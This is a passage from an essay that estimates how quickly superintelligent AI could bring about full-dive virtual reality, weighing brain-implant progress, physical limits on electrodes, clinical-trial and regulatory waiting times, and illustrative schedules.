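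If the loop is strong, superintelligence might follow automated AI research within a year or two, and a full-dive project would soon have an almost unlimited supply of engineers. But AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers and often produce clear scores. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world.

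Chalmers's analysis helps explain why a rapid rise in one ability need not carry over to others. An ability such as programming might improve itself, because better programmers can build still better ones. Most other abilities improve only if they depend on the self-improving one. Designing a safe electrode probably depends partly on programming and reasoning, but also on facts about living tissue that nobody has measured. If the acceleration were narrow, the first result might be a superhuman programmer that knew no more about the brain than today's neuroscientists.

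Even with a broad acceleration, physical technology might advance slowly. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, write that generally superhuman AI "may not significantly accelerate technological progress", because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In a note, they suggest that AI could help develop brain interfaces faster, but they call this more speculative and do not estimate how much time it would save.

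## What full-dive virtual reality needs from a brain interface

Estimating how hard full dive is to build takes the kind of analysis that Denain and Ho of Epoch AI called for in July 2026. It builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out a plausible way to build a machine that nobody can build yet. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did this for communications satellites about 19 years early, proposing that three of them in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. His proposal showed that such a system was possible, but not when anyone would build it.

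Denain and Ho also want analysts to vary their assumptions about AI. An analyst might estimate how long a technology would take if AIs matched human experts and worked at human speed, then how long if they worked a hundred times faster.

We can define full dive modestly as an experience in which a healthy volunteer lies on a bed for an hour and seems to walk along a beach. They see well enough to read a sign, feel the sand under their feet, and see the view turn when they turn their head. Afterwards they get up unharmed. We can also assume the tenfold speed-up from AI that Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. We then need to compare what the device must do with what implants can do now.

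### What the device has to do

- **Write sensations.** The device must produce sight, hearing, touch, balance, smell, taste and body position, the sense that tells people where their limbs are when their eyes are shut.
- **Read intended movement.** It must detect what the user is trying to do with their legs, hands, head, eyes and voice.
- **Block the real body.** The user's muscles must stay still, and sensations from the bed must not compete with sensations from the beach.
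- **Close the loop.** Each movement must change the sensations within milliseconds, or the world will seem to lag behind the user.
- **Stay safe for years.** The device must keep working without injuring the brain.

The beach walk could probably leave out smell and taste at first. Sight and sound are easy to block, since a dark room and earplugs remove most of both. Touch and body position are much harder to block, because the user would still feel the mattress and know that their legs were lying flat.

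A spinal anaesthetic can stop movement and feeling for hours, but only in the lower part of the body, and drugs that relax all the muscles also stop breathing. The brain does better during dreaming sleep, when it keeps most muscles slack while breathing continues. An implant that could switch this on in a waking person would solve much of the problem, but no implant in medical use does this. Researchers can learn little about how to do it from trials of movement implants, because the participants are already paralysed.

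### Reading intended movement

Current implants come closest to what full dive needs in reading attempted movements. When a person tries to move, cells in the motor cortex, a strip on the brain's surface, fire in different patterns for different movements. This continues even after an injury cuts the route to the muscles, so a program can still learn which pattern goes with which attempted movement.

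Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which two paralysed people typed using a brain implant. They selected each key by attempting one of 30 finger movements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. The faster of the two, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong.

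Decoding attempted speech is faster. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a 2023 system that recorded from 192 channels, divided the signals into 50-millisecond slices and estimated which speech sound the person was attempting in each. A language model turned the sounds into sentences at 62 words a minute. The system got 23.8% of the words wrong, though newer systems make fewer mistakes.

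Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, uses more electrodes. Its N1 implant has 1,024 of them on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot helps insert into the motor cortex, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by November 2026, when American regulators let it begin a trial that could support an application to sell the device.

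Engineers measure such devices in bits per second. Picking the right target out of 1,024 once a second conveys ten bits per second. Able-bodied people reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several Neuralink participants have matched that rate, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

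Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives much higher figures for a rival implant: over 200 bits a second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, or over 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. But these figures come from a preclinical benchmark, not from patients using the device, and Paradromics warns that benchmark performance can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

A cursor moves in two dimensions, while one human hand has more than twenty independent joint movements, so even a perfect mouse replacement is far from control of a virtual body. Software could supply much of the missing detail. In a video game, pushing a stick forward makes a character walk, and the program generates the leg movements. A full-dive system could fill in ordinary walking in the same way and reserve its bandwidth for deliberate movements. This might feel wrong when the user stumbled or danced,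 but it makes reading signals from the brain the least worrying of the interface's main functions.

### Writing sight

PRIMA, an eye implant from the American company Science Corporation, has some of the best trial results for artificial sight. It is for people who have lost their central vision because the light-sensitive cells in the middle of the retina have died. A surgeon places a chip two millimetres square under the dead patch. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into pulses of current that stimulate the next layer of retinal cells, which largely survive the disease. The signal then travels along the optic nerve as usual.

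*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 38 people received the chip and 32 took the eye tests a year later. Twenty-six of those 32 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation, and the average gain was 25.5 letters. Without zoom, their vision averaged 20/417, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 417 feet. That is almost exactly the limit for pixels of this size. With zoom and higher contrast, participants could read print as small as 20/42.

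The gains came with complications. Nineteen people had 26 serious adverse events, four of them severe, and most occurred within two months of surgery. Answers to a questionnaire about daily life showed no change in behaviour, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Science Corporation helped fund the trial and analysed the data. According to Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, PRIMA won European approval in July 2026 and can go on sale in 30 countries.

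Reading again after years of blindness is a great improvement, but the picture is still very crude compared with what the beach walk requires. Five patients in an earlier trial saw patterns in white or yellow, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces*. A healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres, roughly 2,600 times as many as PRIMA has pixels. The chip also relies on the retina to help turn light into nerve signals. It would be no use to a healthy volunteer, whose light-sensitive cells still work and cover the place where the chip would go.

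An implant in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, would bypass the eye. Several research groups have put small ones into blind volunteers, who typically see scattered spots of light. Neuralink's version is called Blindsight. In March 2025 Musk said a person would receive it by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. The company has published results only from monkeys, however. *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) reports that he said on 3 December 2026 that the first implant would come "soon", and that nobody had yet tested it in people. Musk expects its resolution to be low at first and eventually very high.

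### The other senses and the delay

The cochlear implant is the most successful of these devices. It stimulates the hearing nerve through roughly twelve to twenty-two contacts, and many deaf people can hold a conversation with one. The brain learns to get a lot of information from a limited signal if the signal arrives in roughly the right places. Music often sounds poor, because so few contacts can't reproduce fine differences in pitch.

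Researchers have made paralysed volunteers feel pressure or tingling in particular fingers by stimulating the part of the cortex that receives signals from the hand. These sensations could help someone hold a cup with a robotic arm. To simulate sand under the whole foot, an interface would have to reach many more sites and also control sensations of texture, temperature and wetness. Surgeons have tested balance implants in the inner ear in small trials. For smell and taste, no device comparable to the cochlear implant is in ordinary medical use.

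The time limit looks easier to meet. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease reads a rhythm in the brain and adjusts its current in loops of under 10 milliseconds, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. But the stimulator changes only a few settings, whereas full dive would have to compute a whole scene. PRIMA's projector shows 30 frames a second, so each image lasts 33 milliseconds, and a decoder that waits for 50 milliseconds of brain activity would add more than that. Natural signals from the foot take tens of milliseconds to reach the brain, though, and a device that writes directly to the cortex would avoid that delay, giving designers some time to spare.

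### Heat, space and data

The devices described so far reach a few hundred or a few thousand sites, and physics limits how far engineers can raise that number. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) calculates the limits for an extreme case, recording every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. A mouse's brain has about 75 million neurons in less than half a cubic centimetre, while a person's has about 80 billion. The calculations were first approximations, and some of the technology has improved since.

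Heat may be the most awkward limit. Brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for hours without severe damage. Marblestone and colleagues used the rate at which blood carries heat away to estimate that a device could continuously release about 40 milliwatts in a mouse's brain, or half a billionth of a watt per neuron. To stay within that limit, electronics embedded in the tissue would have needed to be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2013.

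The next constraint is space inside the brain. "Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording" assumes that a device could displace at most 1% of the brain's volume, a first guess because nobody had established the real threshold. A neuron's signal falls by nearly two-thirds every 28 micrometres, so an electrode can't detect cells much more than 130 micrometres away. About 130,000 well-placed electrodes would bring every neuron in a mouse's brain within range. But each electrode would pick up signals from about 800 neurons at once, and even perfect software probably couldn't separate them all. At ten neurons per electrode, an optimistic figure for the software of the time, a mouse's brain would need 7.5 million electrodes.

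All those signals also have to leave the brain. At one bit per neuron every millisecond, a mouse brain would produce 75 billion bits a second. Compression could reduce this by a factor of 10 to 100, but a chip that compressed the data inside the brain would use power and produce more heat.

Full dive wouldn't need a connection to every neuron. Suppose it needed a million electrodes, each on its own shaft 50 micrometres wide and 2.5 millimetres long, like some that researchers have used in monkeys. The shafts would take up about 4.9 cubic centimetres. They would displace 0.4% of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre human brain if they were spread throughout it, which is within the limit. But they would displace about half of the tissue if they were packed into ten cubic centimetres of visual cortex. Putting sixteen electrodes on each shaft, as on Neuralink's threads, would reduce that to 3%, and thinner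 threads would lower it further.

So a million electrodes might fit, with good engineering. Sending out their full recordings, at 10,000 samples a second and ten bits per sample, would take 100 billion bits a second, the same rate as for the whole mouse brain. These figures cover only reading from the brain. A device that writes to it must also deliberately put energy into the tissue, under the same limits on heat and space.

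### Other routes into the brain

**Light and ultrasound.** Brain tissue scatters visible light within 25 to 200 micrometres, so a lamp outside the head can't pick out a cell deep inside it. Optical fibres placed in the tissue work better, but to control neurons with light, researchers usually have to add a gene that makes the cells respond to it. Ultrasound travels much further through soft tissue, and Merge Labs has named it as a way to avoid putting implants into the brain. But based on figures from Marblestone and colleagues, half a centimetre of skull would weaken 10-megahertz ultrasound about a hundred-billionfold. At half a megahertz, most of the amplitude gets through, but the wavelength is three millimetres, and a cube of brain that wide contains nearly two million neurons.

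Ultrasound's imprecision is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid surgery. A superintelligence might design molecules that make selected cells respond to ultrasound, so the beam wouldn't have to be precise. But someone would then have to deliver those molecules to the right cells in a healthy person's brain, which replaces the surgical problem with a drug or gene-therapy problem.

**Devices in the blood.** The company Synchron threads a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein to a spot beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. Kurzweil's nanobots would enter the capillaries, the finest vessels. The idea has a sound basis, because capillaries pass within a few tens of micrometres of nearly every neuron, well inside an electrode's range. But tiny devices would still need power, and they couldn't all send their data by radio. Transmitters need to be about a wavelength apart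 to work independently, and at 10 gigahertz a wavelength is three centimetres. Ultrasound inside the skull suits them better, since its wavelength at 10 megahertz is only 0.15 millimetres. A more basic danger is that a nanobot could get stuck in a capillary, block it and starve nearby cells.

Science Corporation is also developing an interface that uses lab-grown neurons to link electronics with the brain, according to Stan. If the new neurons connected with the brain's own, engineers might reach many more neurons without pushing a wire towards each, but they would have less control over where the connections went.

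**Emulation**, also called mind uploading, would let a simulated world feed a copied brain's senses directly, with no tissue to overheat. By one rough definition, the human brain performs the equivalent of at least 10^17 calculations a second, and large computer clusters already exceed that. Measuring the brain is the hard part. Each cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex contains nearly a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a copy would have to reproduce their behaviour as well as their positions.

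Even a perfect brain emulation would put only a copy of the person in the virtual world. Whether that copy is the same person is a philosophical question that better scanning can't answer. Emulation therefore replaces full dive only for people who would accept being copied. But a less complete simulation of the brain's visual or touch areas might be very useful to implant designers, who could test stimulation patterns on it before trying them on a volunteer.

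### From a thousand channels to a million

The number of channels is the easiest part of the project to put on a timetable. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to about a million would take ten doublings. Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, ten doublings would take about seventy years, or about seven if AI made the work ten times faster.

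The count covers neurons, mostly in laboratory animals, not channels in human implants. The two are roughly comparable, because electrodes in long-term implants pick up about one identifiable neuron each on average. Channel counts in human implants have grown at a similar pace. The first volunteer in the BrainGate trials received an implant with 96 channels in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received one with 1,024 in January 2024, which works out to a doubling about every 5.7 years. Two implants are too few to establish a reliable trend, and companies now have far more money than the early laboratories had, so the table also includes a faster pace.

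| Doubling time | Ten doublings without AI | With everything ten times faster | With one year per doubling that can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 70 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| 5.7 years | 57 years | 5.7 years | 15 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |

The last column gives the time needed if engineers must spend a year of each doubling watching how living brains tolerate the new device. Ten of the twelve to sixteen years are then spent waiting, so the past trend hardly matters. A superintelligence might avoid most of that wait by going from a thousand channels to a hundred thousand in one step, though a cautious surgeon might not agree to such a large jump.

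A million channels is a reasonable guess for detailed sight in one eye, because one optic nerve has about a million fibres, but the actual requirement isn't known. Hearing might need far fewer channels, and touch over the whole body might need another million.

### Knowing what to write

More channels don't reliably bring better performance. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks, leaving 10% to 15% of his electrodes working, while 39% of the second patient's electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Yet the first patient set a personal record of 9.51 bits a second, as fast as with a computer mouse, with only about 15% of his electrodes active, or roughly 150 channels, as ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports. Better software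 made up for the missing electrodes, which was possible because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about a movement.

When writing to the brain, an extra electrode helps only if somebody knows what to send through it, and nobody yet knows which patterns of stimulation would produce a chosen experience. An older eye implant called Argus II had large, widely spaced electrodes, which limited its resolution. According to Holz and colleagues, the electrodes also activated passing nerve fibres from distant parts of the retina, which distorted the map of the scene that reached the brain. More electrodes of the same kind would have sent more signals to the wrong places. PRIMA works better partly because it stimulates cells at an earlier stage of visual processing, so the retina can still process the signal.

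A device in the cortex can't hand over as much of the work. In principle, researchers could try different patterns of stimulation and ask a volunteer what each one felt like. Suppose that each electrode is either on or off and that the volunteer judges one pattern a second for eight hours a day. Testing every combination of 20 electrodes would take 36 days. Testing every combination of 30 would take about a century, even without varying the timing or strength of the pulses. A million electrodes would have far too many combinations for trial and error without a theory.

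A superintelligence could help most here. It could look for the rules that connect patterns with sensations, so that a few thousand well-chosen tests could replace billions. It could also study recordings from people looking at real grass and design stimulation to recreate the same activity, if the implant could record and stimulate precisely enough. Programs already do a small version of this when they search for the best stimulator settings for each Parkinson's patient, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests that models trained on many people's recordings could cut the time to calibrate an implant for a new user from hours to minutes. But the Parkinson's task is easier, because the stimulators have few settings and instruments can measure the symptom being treated.

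The quality of a simulated beach has no such measure, so the project would keep needing human testers. In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech, improving software that lets him make phone calls in an artificial voice. The engineers don't have implants, so they couldn't feel whether a change was good, Tesla Mag reports. Working beside him shortened each round of testing from weeks to hours.

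## Which experiments, trials and construction could be hurried

Neuralink's engineers saved weeks by moving into the patient's home, because messages and appointments had taken up most of each round of testing. The move would have saved no time if they had been waiting for tissue to heal. Forecasting full dive requires estimating how much of each stage, from the first experiment to the factory, is spent on thinking and organising and how much on events that nobody can rush.

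### How much evidence a superintelligence needs

A superintelligence that could learn a great deal from very little data would need few experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI, made a well-known case for this in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In the story, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit a second, and after about seven weeks they have sent a picture of four million bits. Scientists narrow the explanations to two, both involving unfamiliar physics, and a second picture ten years later lets them discard one. By the fifth picture, their theory predicts almost exactly what they see.

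Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that each extra bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But at that rate twenty bits could pick one possibility out of a million, and a video frame contains millions of bits.

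titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replies that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. Two apples falling past a webcam don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The pull between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit and from starlight photographed during an eclipse, and a video of an apple contains neither. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that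 included neither theory of gravity.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, while titotal asks whether it would know enough to use it. Titotal's question matters more for full dive, because an engineer has to know which theory is right. But titotal agrees that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists would have worked out the laws far faster. A real superintelligence would start with every published experiment rather than three frames of video.

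Yudkowsky himself mentions that data can't reveal anything about a quantity it isn't correlated with, which is the limit that matters most here. Published recordings from the visual cortex probably contain a lot of information that no human has noticed about how the brain represents a beach, but they contain very little about how a new kind of electrode will behave after ten years in a living brain, because nobody has left one there that long.

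Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models also lack a way to leap to a new explanation when data are scarce. Like Genewein and colleagues, he uses general relativity as a test case. If he is right, these models will contribute less to neuroscience than their other abilities suggest, but a superintelligence might not share this weakness.

Yudkowsky's story ends much like the scenario that Kelly called thinkism. The humans read a few alien physics papers, spend about a century on the aliens' version of protein folding, and get nanomachines built from vials that arrive by post. All this takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens, so the century of protein work lasts about a twentieth of a second for them. Most of the three days presumably goes on laboratories and deliveries. Even in this story, then, very fast thinkers rely on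 other people's experiments and have to wait for deliveries. They finish in three days because the nanomachines work the first time.

### What simulation can replace

Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in brain tissue, but the consequences of those laws are hard to calculate. The behaviour of a material follows from the Schrödinger equation, which describes its electrons and how they interact. An exact solution has to cover every combination of positions the electrons might occupy. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If each electron can take only ten positions in each of three dimensions, there are 10^84 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

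Physicists therefore use approximations, but the good ones slow down sharply as the number of electrons grows. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute to simulate 100 electrons with a common fast method, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. It would need almost two years for 10,000. The running time of a more accurate method grows with the fourth power, so if it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 19,000 years for 10,000. A single neuron contains trillions of atoms. Even the more accurate method gets one basic electrical property of zinc oxide wrong by about a tenth.

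Simulating a brain electron by electron would take too much computing, but that leaves plenty of room for useful approximations. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving this equation. A superintelligence would surely find better shortcuts, though nobody knows how good a shortcut the mathematics allows. Kelly's point about simulated cells still applies, and researchers would have to check the approximations against real tissue.

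Much of the engineering would need few such checks. Engineers can already calculate how current spreads from an electrode, how much a chip warms the tissue around it and how a thread bends as the brain moves. They can also speed up some of the ageing by soaking electrodes in hot salt water. A common rule of thumb is that each extra 10°C doubles the rate of wear, so at 67°C, 30°C above body temperature, ten years of wear would take about 15 months. The rule works for some kinds of damage to metals and plastics, but scarring can't be sped up this way because living cells would die at that temperature.

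Researchers can also simulate the experience of having an implant. In the early 1990s, Robert Shannon and colleagues built a device that processed sound as a cochlear implant does and played the result as bands of noise. *History of the Cochlear Implant* (Henkel, 2013) reports that they found four bands were enough for people to understand speech well. Full-dive developers could similarly use a headset to show healthy volunteers what a proposed implant would let them see. They could then find out how much detail a convincing beach needs without operating on anyone, though they would still need people to look at the images.

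Collecting volunteers' reports takes little time, but learning is slower. People who get a cochlear implant usually improve for months as they get used to its signals. A superintelligence could give them better exercises, but their brains would still have to change. Some facts about learning take years to discover. Graeme Clark's team in Melbourne gave implants to children and waited to see how they learned to talk. The team found that the age at surgery strongly affected how well the children understood speech, with the best results in babies under 12 months. It would have been hard to predict that age from a model of the ear.

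Learning how the brain and the device change each other takes the longest. Scar tissue forms around an electrode over weeks and months, the brain shifts slightly, and some nearby cells die. These changes make the signals drift, so the software has to adapt. When a device reads brain signals, software can correct for drift by comparing its output with what the user was trying to do. If drift in a device that writes signals to the brain made sand feel like needles, the user would have to notice and report it. A superintelligence could predict these changes better if it had records from people who had lived with implants for decades. Such records exist for cochlear implants and for stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease, but not for any device with a million channels.

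### From first sound to approved implant

The cochlear implant is the closest precedent for full dive, since no other implant has given so many people a useful artificial sense. Henkel's timeline begins in Paris in 1957, when the surgeon Eyriès implanted a coil made by his colleague Djourno, and the patient heard sound when current flowed through it. By 1961, William House and John Doyle in Los Angeles had implanted a single gold electrode in three patients. House's team had a wearable device in 1972. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a single-channel version for adults in 1984, 27 years after the operation in Paris.

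One channel let people notice sounds but rarely follow speech. Clark wanted to solve that with several channels. *From Silence to Sound* (Montgomery and Mankekar, 2024) traces his work from 1967 to a first implant in 1978, a successful clinical trial in 1982 and FDA approval for adults in 1985, though Henkel dates the approval to 1987.

Counting from the earlier date, Clark took 11 years to reach his first patient and seven more to reach approval. Better thinking could have saved much of the 11 years. For example, Clark had to work out how to push an electrode round the spiral of the inner ear. He found the answer while playing with a shell at the beach, when he realised that a blade of grass with a flexible tip could follow the turns. Colleagues also called the idea futile or the surgery reckless. Henkel credits a 1977 report from the University of Pittsburgh with making cochlear implants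 respectable enough for American government funding, so some of the field's early delay came from the need to persuade people and raise money.

The seven years after the first operation would have been harder to shorten. Even if Clark had spent the 11 years before it only thinking, and had thought a hundred times faster, he would still have needed a little over seven years in total. Wider use took even longer. The FDA approved implants with several channels for children aged two and over in 1990, for those aged 18 months in 1998 and for one-year-olds in 2000. Doctors presumably wanted to see how older patients fared before they operated on younger ones, and greater intelligence would not have shortened the time needed to observe those patients.

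### Eleven months to a vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster testing can go when governments are desperate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says vaccine development normally takes about ten years or longer. Chinese authorities shared the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna (2020) says it and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The table gives that vaccine's timeline up to its emergency authorisation in the United States.

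| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making, checking and delivering the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 |
| Preparing for the first injection | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and review | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have made it available only two days sooner. The two-day design also relied on earlier laboratory work. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes how American government researchers had already found two small changes that hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

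COVID-19 vaccine developers saved most of the usual ten years, without a superintelligence, by doing several steps at the same time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* reports that they overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies. They also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked a lot of money but saved months.

Some steps still had to follow others. Moderna's development plan (2020) lists what the company needed before its large trial could start, including results from people who had received both doses in the first trial, a safety report from the second trial and evidence from animals. Moderna then had to wait for some of the large trial's roughly 30,000 participants to catch the virus. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the trial found the vaccine 94.1% effective, based on 196 cases.

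With twice as many volunteers, those cases would have appeared in roughly half the time. But the doses were 28 days apart, and the researchers measured protection from 14 days after the second dose, so a trial of any size would have produced no usable cases in its first six weeks. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose.

Amodei cites these vaccines as evidence that trials can be quick. But no emergency would justify taking risks with a full-dive implant. Two months of follow-up made sense for a vaccine because serious side effects usually appear within weeks, whereas an implant can break, move or become infected years after the operation.

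### Getting permission to use healthy brains

A brain implant takes a slower route to the American market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* explains that a device's route depends on its class. A new implant that wrote sensations into the brain would almost certainly be in the highest class, which requires the company to provide strong evidence that the device is safe and effective.

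The company would begin with laboratory and animal tests and then apply for an investigational device exemption. FDA staff explained in a public webinar that this exemption allows doctors to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. A small feasibility study comes first, and the company usually changes the device in response. A larger pivotal study then provides the main evidence for the company's application to sell the device, which the FDA reviews. This process would take the makers of a full-dive implant several years even if every study succeeded.

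They would also have little guidance. The FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) gives advice on feasibility and pivotal studies, but only for devices that restore lost movement or sensation to those patients. Developers of other brain interfaces should ask the agency for feedback before they apply, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA finalizes 'leapfrog' guidance on use of thought-controlled tech in paralysis patients*. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that an earlier draft encouraged companies to start small human studies early because there were too few good ways to test brain interfaces outside people. A superintelligence could speed up work on better tests.

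Regulators and ethics boards weigh a device's risks against its benefit to the patient. A paralysed person who could type again might reasonably accept a small chance of a brain haemorrhage. Someone who can walk on a real beach gains much less from a simulated one, so the acceptable risk is far smaller. 3ntrope (2024), a user of r/singularity, thinks full dive could easily be 50 to 100 years away just because most countries would consider such trials unethical without a medical need. The obstacle is real, but the post gives no calculation for those numbers.

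Showing that a risk is small takes a lot of people. If nobody in a trial of n people suffers a particular injury, the researchers can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3 in n. A trial of 30 people with no such injury therefore rules out only risks above about one in ten. To show that the risk is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 people, and for one in ten thousand, about 30,000. Developers could recruit all of them at once, but if the injury takes five years to appear, they would still have to wait five years to detect it.

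Healthy people can have elective surgery, and millions have had laser eye surgery or breast implants. But regulators might treat full dive the way the FDA treated silicone breast implants. From 1992 to 2006, while questions remained about long-term harm, the FDA largely kept the implants from women who wanted them for cosmetic reasons but allowed them for reconstruction after cancer surgery. Developers of full dive would probably have to start with patients who had lost a sense or the use of their limbs, and move on to healthy volunteers once those patients had done well for some years.

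A superintelligence might make this caution unnecessary by becoming very good at repairing the damage. If doctors could stop any bleed, clear any infection and remove the device without leaving any damage, a rare complication would matter much less. But someone would have to test those repairs on people with injured brains.

### What would save time and what would only save effort

Parallel trials save time when researchers would otherwise test one design after another. Suppose ten possible electrode coatings each need two years in living tissue. Testing them in turn would take 20 years, while testing them together would take two. More laboratories can't shorten those two years. Similarly, following 10,000 people with an implant for one year provides as many person-years of data as following 1,000 people for ten. Researchers could estimate a steady risk such as infection equally well from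 either trial, but they couldn't learn from the one-year trial what happens in the sixth year.

Better predictive models save time by preventing failures. If the laboratory could test all ten coatings at once, a model that correctly ruled out nine of them would save much laboratory work but no time. It would save two years if it kept the team from choosing a bad coating, discovering the mistake and starting again. A model might also find an early warning sign, such as a protein in the blood after one month that predicted scarring after ten years. For a completely new device, researchers would have to wait ten years to confirm the link, unless older implants were similar enough that researchers could confirm it from existing records.

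A device that worked from outside the skull would save the most time. It would require no operation or healing and would avoid much of the argument about elective surgery. A user who felt unwell could take it off. Human testing could therefore start much sooner. The long-term effects of stimulating the brain for thousands of hours would still be unknown, and if the device relied on altered genes or injected molecules, it would still need much of the slow testing.

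Moving to a country with looser rules would save the time spent on forms, reviews and negotiation, which took up much of the superintelligent researcher's schedule in Luuk's simulations, but it wouldn't make a scar form faster. A country could also let companies skip the follow-up, so a first dive could happen years earlier, at the volunteer's risk. Other countries might then ban the technology after a serious injury, which would delay it by far more time than the shortcut had saved.

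Robot surgeons would mostly save human effort. In a project lasting years, making a two-hour operation ten times faster would bring the first dive forward by less than a day. Robots would become important once large numbers of people wanted the device. A million two-hour operations would occupy about a thousand surgeons for a year, even if they did nothing else, and few countries have brain surgeons to spare.

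Some parts of construction could be hurried more than others. Much of the time it takes to build a factory is spent on planning, permits, waiting for parts and nights when nobody is working. Robots that worked all 168 hours of the week would put in more than four times as many hours as people on a 40-hour week. Some physical processes would still be slow. Builders usually wait 28 days for concrete to reach its full design strength, though they can load it earlier, use a faster-setting mix or build in steel. A chip typically spends about three months in the factory, because machines have to add and remove many layers one after another. A superintelligence that revised an implant's chip four times would therefore wait about a year, unless it made several versions in the same batch.

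Construction need not delay the first dive much, because existing factories could make a few thousand prototypes. Companies could build the larger factory while the trials were running, as the vaccine makers did. If the trials failed, the factory would be wasted, so only somebody with a lot of money or very cheap robots could do this.

### An illustrative schedule

The following numbers are invented and only show how the parts fit together. Suppose human researchers would need 40 years to reach full dive, made up of 30 years of thinking and 10 years of waiting that can't overlap with it. If thought becomes s times faster and waiting h times faster, then

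total time = 30 ÷ s + 10 ÷ h

If thinking is a hundred times faster and the waiting is unchanged, the project takes 0.3 + 10 = 10.3 years. Making thinking a thousand times faster saves only about three more months. Halving the wait instead saves five years and brings the total to 5.3 years.

The result depends mainly on how much of the 40 years is waiting:

| Waiting, out of 40 years | Thought 100 times faster | Waiting also halved |
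|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 10.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 20 years | 20.2 years | 10.2 years |
| 30 years | 30.1 years | 15.1 years |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a quarter of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than four times faster, however quick the rest becomes. People who assume the same superintelligence but disagree about whether full dive involves four years of waiting or twenty will disagree about its arrival date by almost 16 years. Nobody has measured how much waiting full dive would involve. In Clark's case, the waiting included at least some of the 11 years before his first operation, but not all of the seven years after it.

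A better design could remove some of the waiting counted as fixed in the table. Suppose the ten years consist of one year of approvals and three generations of implant, each of which spends three years in living brains before engineers know what to change. A superintelligence that got the first generation right would cut the waiting to four years, and the project would take 4.3 years. If it also halved the remaining waiting, the project would take 2.3 years, which is what people who expect full dive within a few years of superintelligence have in mind.

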